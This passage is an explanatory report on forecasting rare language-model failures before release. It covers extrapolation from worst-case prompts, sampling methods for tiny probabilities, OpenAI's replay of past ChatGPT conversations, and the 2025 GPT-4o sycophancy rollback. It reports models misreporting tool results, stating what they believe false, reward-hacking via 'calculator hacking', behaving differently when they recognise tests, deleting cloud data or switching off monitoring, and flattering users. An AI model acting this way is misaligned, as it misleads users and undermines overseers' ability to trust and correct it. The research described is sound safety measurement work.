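Suppose people send the model n prompts after release, with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ. Jones and colleagues define three measures of the overall risk:

- The worst-query risk is the largest of the n probabilities, max(p₁, …, pₙ).
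- The behaviour frequency is the fraction of prompts with p above a chosen threshold τ, such as 50%. It covers prompts that produce the behaviour routinely.
- The aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each prompt once.

All three depend on the elicitation probabilities of the worst prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 prompt in n exceeds. The forecast of the worst-query risk for n prompts is Q(n). The behaviour frequency is 1/n′, where Q(n′) = τ. To forecast the aggregate risk, the researchers simulate a deployment by drawing probabilities at random, using measured values for ordinary prompts and forecast values for prompts more extreme than any in the test.

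### Fitting the line

A test of 1,000 prompts gives a rough idea of Q(100) and Q(1,000) but contains no information about Q(1,000,000) unless the probabilities follow some pattern. To find one, Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. It is −2.63 when p is one in a million and 0.37 when p is 50%. The score has no upper limit, so a line extended through the scores can never give a probability above 100%.

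Let S(s) be the fraction of prompts that score above s. The researchers assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this fraction falls along a straight line:

ln S(s) = a × s + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. They find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. By definition, a fraction 1/n of prompts score above the level that corresponds to Q(n). If we call that level sₙ, then

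−ln n = a × sₙ + b

sₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

Q(n) = e^(−e^(−sₙ))

The published formula for sₙ has a minus sign in front of b, which appears to be a slip.

They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution that describes the largest value in many kinds of large sample and whose upper tail has this straight-line form. The Gumbel is one of three possible families for the largest value in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They justify choosing it by analogy with how models improve with longer training, so the main support for the method is how accurate its forecasts are.

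Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest-scoring prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest has a probability of 1 in a million. These are roughly the worst prompt in 1,000 and the worst in 100. Drawing the line through only these two points, to keep the arithmetic short, gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.5.

| Prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability |
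|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.41 to the score. Using the sign as published would make the forecast for 10,000 prompts 99% instead of 0.2%.

The same line gives the other two measures. About 1 prompt in 2.6 million would have an elicitation probability above 10%. If the line also describes the milder prompts, answering a million prompts once each would produce 1.3 failures on average, with a 74% chance of at least one, even though the worst of those prompts fails only 6.5% of the time. Running each of the 1,000 test prompts once would have had less than a 1-in-5,000 chance of producing any failure.

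### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for dangerous information. For each of 19 questions about chemicals and biological agents, they used a version of Claude that was not trained to refuse to write 100,000 prompts designed to get the answer from another model. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They divided the prompts into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the worst prompt in the deployment.

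In a second experiment, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions under each prompt, and one of the options was undesirable, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model picked the undesirable option.

For comparison, they used a simpler "log-normal" forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores. It therefore extrapolates from typical prompts, while the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten worst. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

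| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel-tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Undesirable choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Undesirable choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The Gumbel-tail method is more accurate than the log-normal forecast in every row, though the two were about equally accurate when the researchers averaged a model's choices over ten questions. It also overestimates risk more often, which is the safer error. For dangerous information, it underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast.

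Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, highlights that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That figure is for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, and the share across all test sizes was 72%. Since the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. Still, a developer who makes a single forecast cannot tell whether it is one of these misses.

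Most of these results rely on the probability of one fixed answer. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers ran 10,000 prompts 100 to 500 times each and counted every answer that contained a key piece of the information. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of three when they assumed that the worst prompt in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. This is probably the most encouraging result in the paper because it comes closest to what a developer wants to know, but the simulated deployments had at most 10,000 prompts.

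None of the experiments forecast failures for a set of prompts more than about 1,000 times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to one day of ChatGPT messages would be an increase of more than a million times. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at such scales because the line on the graph only has to be somewhat longer. But the further the line extends, the more a small error in its slope changes the forecast. In the made-up example, if the worst of the 1,000 prompts had by chance been about three times less or more likely to fail, drawing the line through the new point would change the forecast for a million prompts from 6.5% to 1.3% or 20%, respectively. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes the slope steadier, but all ten come from the same small test.

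The method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. The researchers suggest taking test prompts from past use or a small trial release. They acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model's defences and that people use new models in new ways.

### A cluster the test missed

Even if the distribution never changes, a small test may miss a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the forecast's error into parts:

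forecast − actual worst score ≈ noise + curvature − missing cluster

The noise comes from random sampling, and its distribution differs between models only in scale. The curvature term appears when the highest scores deviate slightly from a straight line. The last term is zero or positive, so it can only make the forecast too low.

An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, shows that the forecast is usually too high when no cluster is missing. This may be why the Gumbel-tail method underestimated only 34% of the time.

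Suppose that 1 in 10,000 prompts in the made-up example belongs to a separate cluster, perhaps prompts in an unusual file format, each of which makes the model fail half the time. A random test of 1,000 prompts will usually contain none of them. The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary prompts, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts is still 1.7%. But those 100,000 prompts will include about ten from the cluster, so the true worst-query risk is at least 50% and about five failures will occur. The forecast can be this wrong even when the ordinary prompts lie on a perfectly straight line.

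Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case by instructing a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, to keep a password secret. Most of the prompts were moderately clever attempts to extract the password, but 0.32% came from a program that searches for text that breaks the model's defences. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of the program's prompts, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

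They also tried real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For eleven open models, they forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The true value was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast at the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst. This comparison is harsh because it uses the worst size for each model and the forecasts used only 44 test prompts.

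The error can also change direction with the size of the test. Some forecasts estimated a similar measure of offensive words on WildChat for ten times as many prompts as were tested. On average, they were too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000, so a developer can't correct the forecast by always adding the same margin. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that the scores level off near a maximum while the fitted line keeps rising, but their checks neither confirmed this nor ruled it out.

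Checking that the test prompts resemble real ones does not solve the problem either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases. In their construction, replacing about two in every N prompts is enough to make the worst result among N prompts arbitrarily worse.

Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. Their first attempt on the WildChat prompts also seemed to work, but the trained models mostly answered ordinary questions with asterisks. Gentler training kept the models usable and reduced the squared error by a factor of about three. However, the training prompts have to include the rare kind, so this method does not help with a kind of failure that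 nobody has sampled.

### Cheaper ways to measure a small probability

The forecasts need an elicitation probability for every test prompt, but it can be read off directly only for a fixed answer. When any harmful answer counts, however it is worded, the obvious method is to run the prompt repeatedly until harmful answers appear. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this for 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, complied with 1.6% of the requests at temperature zero. When the researchers ran each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1, the model complied at least once with 74% of them.

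Ten thousand runs per prompt are too expensive for a large test. Importance sampling reduces the number by running an altered model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. If the altered model produces k answers, the estimate for the original model is

(1/k) × the sum, over the harmful answers, of P(answer) / P′(answer)

where P is the probability that the original model gives an answer and P′ the probability that the altered one does. For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs and the altered model once in ten, and that every harmful answer is 1,000 times less likely from the original. In 500 runs, the altered model will produce about 50 harmful answers. Each counts as 1/1,000, so the estimate is 50/1,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 runs of the original model, the developer would almost certainly see no harmful answers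 at all.

Angell and colleagues make the altered model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the original model's internal activity as it runs. They get the pattern by comparing that activity on safe and unsafe examples. In practice, the ratios vary widely from answer to answer, and a few large ones can make up most of the sum, so the method reduces the number of runs by less than in the example. Their estimates still matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and 500 runs were enough to measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

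They also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how the model responds when other people phrase the same request differently.

The researchers used 30% of these rewordings to forecast the worst-case risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were quite accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The smaller group was therefore very unlikely to miss a whole cluster, which makes this task easier than forecasting real use.

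Importance sampling requires access to the model's internal numbers or at least its token probabilities. A second model usually judges which answers are harmful, and its mistakes carry over into the estimate. Angell and colleagues also tested only single exchanges, not long conversations.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and shifts computing effort between unfinished answers. The program starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals to copy the openings that look likely to end badly and drop some of the others. Each opening carries a weight that corrects for the copying.

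Suppose 4 of 100 openings look dangerous, and the program replaces the 100 with 50 copies drawn from the dangerous openings and 50 drawn from the ordinary ones. The dangerous copies still represent 4% of the total, so each has a weight of 0.04/50, or 0.0008. If five of them end in a harmful answer and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4%. The estimate is right on average even if the program chooses the wrong openings to copy, but it is noisier.

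The reported gains are modest. On one prompt that led a small story-writing model to a toxic ending about once in 80,000 runs, the best version of the method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping the openings by how toxic they already were made the method less efficient than ordinary sampling, because the first few words did little to predict the ending. If the developer later broadens the definition of harm, the old answers still give an unbiased estimate. Importance sampling may not allow this, because a model altered to produce one kind of harmful answer may never produce the newly included kinds.

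Pernice and Aranguri report a larger reduction in test runs from blending the original model with a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed. Harmful answers are common when the blend is mostly the modified version, and become rarer as the original's share rises. The researchers measure the rate of harmful answers at several blends and extend the trend to the original alone. This method distinguished prompts that fail at least once in 100,000 runs from prompts that never do as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer runs. Its probability estimates for individual prompts may be less reliable, because the result only measures how well it sorts them into these two groups. The trend is also an empirical pattern in one small model, Qwen 3 4B.

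*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which adapts similar techniques from physics, suggests combining precise estimates for a few prompts with the extrapolation that Jones and colleagues use. Better sampling would measure the prompts in the test more accurately and extrapolation would cover the prompts outside it, but neither would reveal a missing cluster.

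Sampling methods also struggle when they cannot find any failures. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied very small models and probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. In this range, methods that search for failing prompts often give an estimate of exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu instead modeled the numbers inside the network and estimated how often these would produce the failure. ARC, an alignment research group, had compared the two approaches in 2024 and found that searching usually worked better, but it described a theoretical exception. If a model scrambled its input with a secure code, anyone could estimate how often a particular output would occur by treating the scrambling as random, even though nobody could find the input that led to it.

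Outsiders who can only send prompts and read answers have fewer options. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. Each stage keeps the prompts that produced the most extreme answers, generates similar ones, and sets a higher threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three thresholds, the overall probability is 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 runs, the paper estimated how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers. But the prompts are strings of tokens that a program generates from random numbers. The resulting probabilities can help a developer compare models on the same artificial prompts, but multiplying them by the number of user messages would not forecast real failures.

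## Replaying past conversations through an unreleased model

Users' past conversations are the obvious source of realistic test prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes "deployment simulation", in which OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations and has a candidate model, one it is testing for release, write the next reply.

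Of all AI tests, replaying past conversations comes closest to a clinical trial that draws its patients from the people who will later take the drug. The match is imperfect because the conversations come from users of an older model. It is like testing a new arthritis drug on patients who take the old one. Most of them may well switch, but the new drug could also attract patients who never took the old one.

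### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to explain a lease, then asks whether the landlord can keep the deposit. If OpenAI's program happens to pick that second question, it keeps the conversation through that question and deletes the rest. The candidate model then writes its own answer, which the user never sees.

The program does this for a large random sample of conversations, after removing names and other identifying details. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and the researchers add any it finds to their list. They then write grading instructions for each item and make no further changes to them. Another language model labels every reply, and the share with each label is the forecast. If 20 of 200,000 replies contain harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.

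After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the observed rate with the forecast. Freezing the grader's instructions stops the researchers from redefining harassment once they know the observed rate, but the grader can still be wrong. If it misses half of all cases both before and after release, the forecast can match the observed rate even though both are half the true rate.

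### Twelve out of thirteen

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before they reply. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of a user's delusions, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

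The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict which kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already used this set in its release decisions. It covers nine kinds of forbidden content, so the three new releases after GPT-5 gave 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in seven.

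Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties. No model gave an unsafe reply to its extremism prompts, so the method could not predict a change in either direction, and the researchers counted that as wrong for all three releases. Such ties are a weakness of a fixed set of prompts, but they explain more than half of the gap between Challenging Prompts and the simulation. On the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. If we include the small changes and leave out only the ties, the simulation was right 17 times out of 24 and Challenging Prompts 16.

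The simulation also estimates how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Across all three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation overstates how good the forecasts are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

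### Compared with assuming no change

GPT-5.4 provided the strictest test. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026. After the model's release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

| Misbehaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
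| Stating as fact what its own reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misreporting or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The team had chosen a scoring rule in advance. If the forecast rate is p, and k of N real replies contain the misbehaviour, the score is

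−[k × ln p + (N − k) × ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better, and the score is lowest when p equals k/N, the observed rate. The score depends on the number of cases, so overestimating a common behaviour by half raises it more than overestimating a rare one by half.

By this measure, the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). That result depends largely on three categories. The simulation did badly on false statements of fact and calculator hacking, and very well on misreported tool results. Without the false-statement category, its average would have been better than the no-change forecast's.

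Two later corrections made the simulation look worse. One fixed GPT-5.2's rate of false statements, which the team had registered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The other strengthened the forecasts based on Challenging Prompts. The simulation still beat those forecasts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the results.

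The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in three of the nine where it changed less. This split favors the simulation, because a no-change forecast is bound to do badly in categories picked for having changed, and nobody knows before release which categories will change.

Still, a no-change forecast can never predict that a new model will be worse. A drug company that assumed every new painkiller carried the same heart risk as the last one could be roughly right for years and then miss the higher risk of Vioxx. The simulation, by contrast, correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2.

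OpenAI published a pilot version of these forecasts at release, in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI forecast harassment in about 47 per 100,000 replies and expected the real rate to be lower, because other safeguards also screen what the model writes. Williams and colleagues later measured a rate of 63 per 100,000.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a ChatGPT model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web, so a user may believe the answer came from a source. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted to reward.

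Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of that release and concluded that it would have found the behaviour before users encountered it. The old conversations only had to include the sort of question that triggers calculator hacking, not examples of it, which is an advantage over testing for a fixed list of known failures. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only new kind of misbehaviour they know of in ChatGPT conversations from the four releases. They also already knew what to look for, like the researchers who searched old medical records for the harm from Vioxx.

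An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The team assumed that the audit would detect any new kind that occurred at least ten times. If so, the result rules out rates above roughly 1 in 35,000. If the audit could detect a new kind from a single case, the rule of three would give a limit of about 1 in 233,000.

The simulation greatly underestimated the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 per 100,000, about 85% lower than GPT-5.2's rate. The real rate was 35.2, more than three times GPT-5.2's and 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

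### Was it the simulation or the prompts?

A forecast can go wrong because users send the new model different prompts, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Let F be the forecast (GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's conversations), S the rate in this second simulation and O the rate observed in real use. Then

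F/O = (F/S) × (S/O)

F, S and O all come from the same model. F and S also come from the same simulation, so F/S measures the effect of their different conversations. S/O measures the flaws of the simulation, because S and O come from the same kind of conversations.

The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Differences between the conversations can therefore explain at most a factor of about 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least eight for the simulation. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from the one that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. The two errors can also cancel out, so a forecast can be accurate even if the simulation was unrealistic.

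This is fairly good news for the method, since engineers can repair a simulation but cannot collect conversations that users have not had yet. However, GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 by only about three months. Even while a single model was in use, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week than it did between successive models. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

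OpenAI has kept changing the simulation. In April, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still called it experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, instead compares two simulations, in which GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol both answer GPT-5.5's conversations, so any flaw that affects both models equally cancels out. The card predicts that forbidden sexual content will rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and reports no calculator hacking. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the simulation's median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

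But these improvements made it impossible to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly, because the old forecasts and the new measurements were no longer comparable. A developer that improves its method with every release may never build a record of how well the method works.

### Can the model tell that it is a replay?

Some models behave better when they recognise that they are, or may be, in a test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can make a dangerous model look safe. A replayed conversation should contain few clues that it is a test, because a real person wrote the user's side of it.

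Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for "metagaming" (reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it).

| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
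|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The detector seems to have relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

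The first two rows are similar, which is strong evidence that replay removes the usual clues that a conversation is a test, at least for this model. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A candidate model has to continue a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect that their style differs from its own. Later models also recognise tests more often.

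### Coding agents

Replay is harder when the model acts as an agent, because its next step depends on what its tools return. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task. OpenAI cannot restore every file and website to its earlier state, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

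Its solution is to have a second language model simulate the tools. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. They gave the second model the original record of each task, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to some services. They then showed a judge the real and simulated continuations of a task and asked which was real. When the second model lacked this extra information, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge was built on GPT-5.4, and a more perceptive judge might still see a difference.

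This kind of simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would seriously misbehave more often than GPT-5.5, for example by deleting cloud data without asking or switching off monitoring. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when its staff used the model, though the absolute rates stayed low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks, Astra, the next major model, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting.

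### Failures that a replay will miss

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a replay of one million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

The replay would therefore miss it about nine times out of ten, yet a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures. OpenAI would have to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Its samples have been smaller, and it does not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

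One remedy is to replay more of the conversations that look risky and then correct for the oversampling, much as importance sampling corrects for an altered model. If a filter could pick out 1% of conversations that contained all of the catastrophic failures, the rate among these would be 1 in 100,000, and replaying one million of them would produce about ten failures. This works only if someone can guess which conversations are risky. Another remedy is to fit a trend to the worst prompts, as Jones and colleagues do, and extrapolate beyond the sample.

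Replaying more old conversations does not reveal failures in uses that those conversations do not contain. Suppose a new model is the first that can send emails for its users. Nobody asked the old model to send one, so no replay tests whether the new model would send a private document to the wrong person. The sample size for that failure is zero, as it was for embryos in the early studies of thalidomide. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not cover such jumps in what a model can do. World events, seasons and newly connected services can also change what people ask.

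The ChatGPT sample also leaves out some existing uses: business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, companies' own software that calls the model, and conversations from anyone who has not let OpenAI use them to improve its models. People may well choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, so the sample could have too few of some conversations in which a bad answer matters most.

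The replay also stops after one reply, so it cannot track harm that grows as the user and the model respond to each other over weeks. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but the graders counted individual bad replies and did not assess what happened to the user afterwards.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Independent researchers cannot read ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts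 were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Replaying WildChat prompts revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although people wrote the prompts more than a year before that model existed. Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour, mostly concerning tools and longer tasks, than for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

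Outsiders usually cannot see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. The larger increase makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model's reasoning expressed doubt.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies, which cannot share their users' chats with one another. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Ordinary chats may therefore give some indication of how a model behaves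 when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a different explanation, that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge, o3, produced almost the same ranking, but this doesn't rule out the bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

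## ChatGPT in 2025: flattery and harm in long conversations

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter its users, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. None of the company's release tests measured it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

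### How the update passed its tests

In one stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to how the model used its memory of each user.

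Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

OpenAI's release process had four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
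| Expert testing | Impressions of staff who spent a long time talking to the model | Some testers felt the model was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem mentioned |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the expert testers did not explicitly flag it. Some were more worried about the model's tone and style. Other teams were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

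OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and a few testers' unease, and it went with the metrics. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, considers this the company's biggest mistake, and OpenAI also calls it the wrong decision. The decision is easier to judge in hindsight, though, and OpenAI does not say how often its testers have had similar concerns about updates that turned out to be harmless.

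OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### A common fault that nobody measured

OpenAI has not published how often the updated model flattered people, but a fault that became clear within a weekend must have been common. If the share of flattering replies rose from 10% to 20%, a developer using the Vioxx formula would need about 200 replies from each model to detect the change, as long as someone graded them for flattery.

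Without such a grader, testing more replies makes no difference. A mathematics test can give full marks to an answer that also calls the user a genius. Running OpenAI's tests a thousand more times would have produced the same good scores.

The A/B test exposed real people to the flattery, but OpenAI counted their approval as a success. A larger test would probably have made the case for release look stronger.

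Later experiments suggest why. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the version that agreed with them. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that its advice was the most useful.

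Such preferences can also fade. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of an open model to make it more or less eager to befriend its users. In the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was four points. They conclude that the short-term ratings developers typically train on overestimate how much people will like this behaviour in the long run.

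After the rollback, OpenAI started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block future launches over personality or honesty problems, even if the A/B results looked good.

### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

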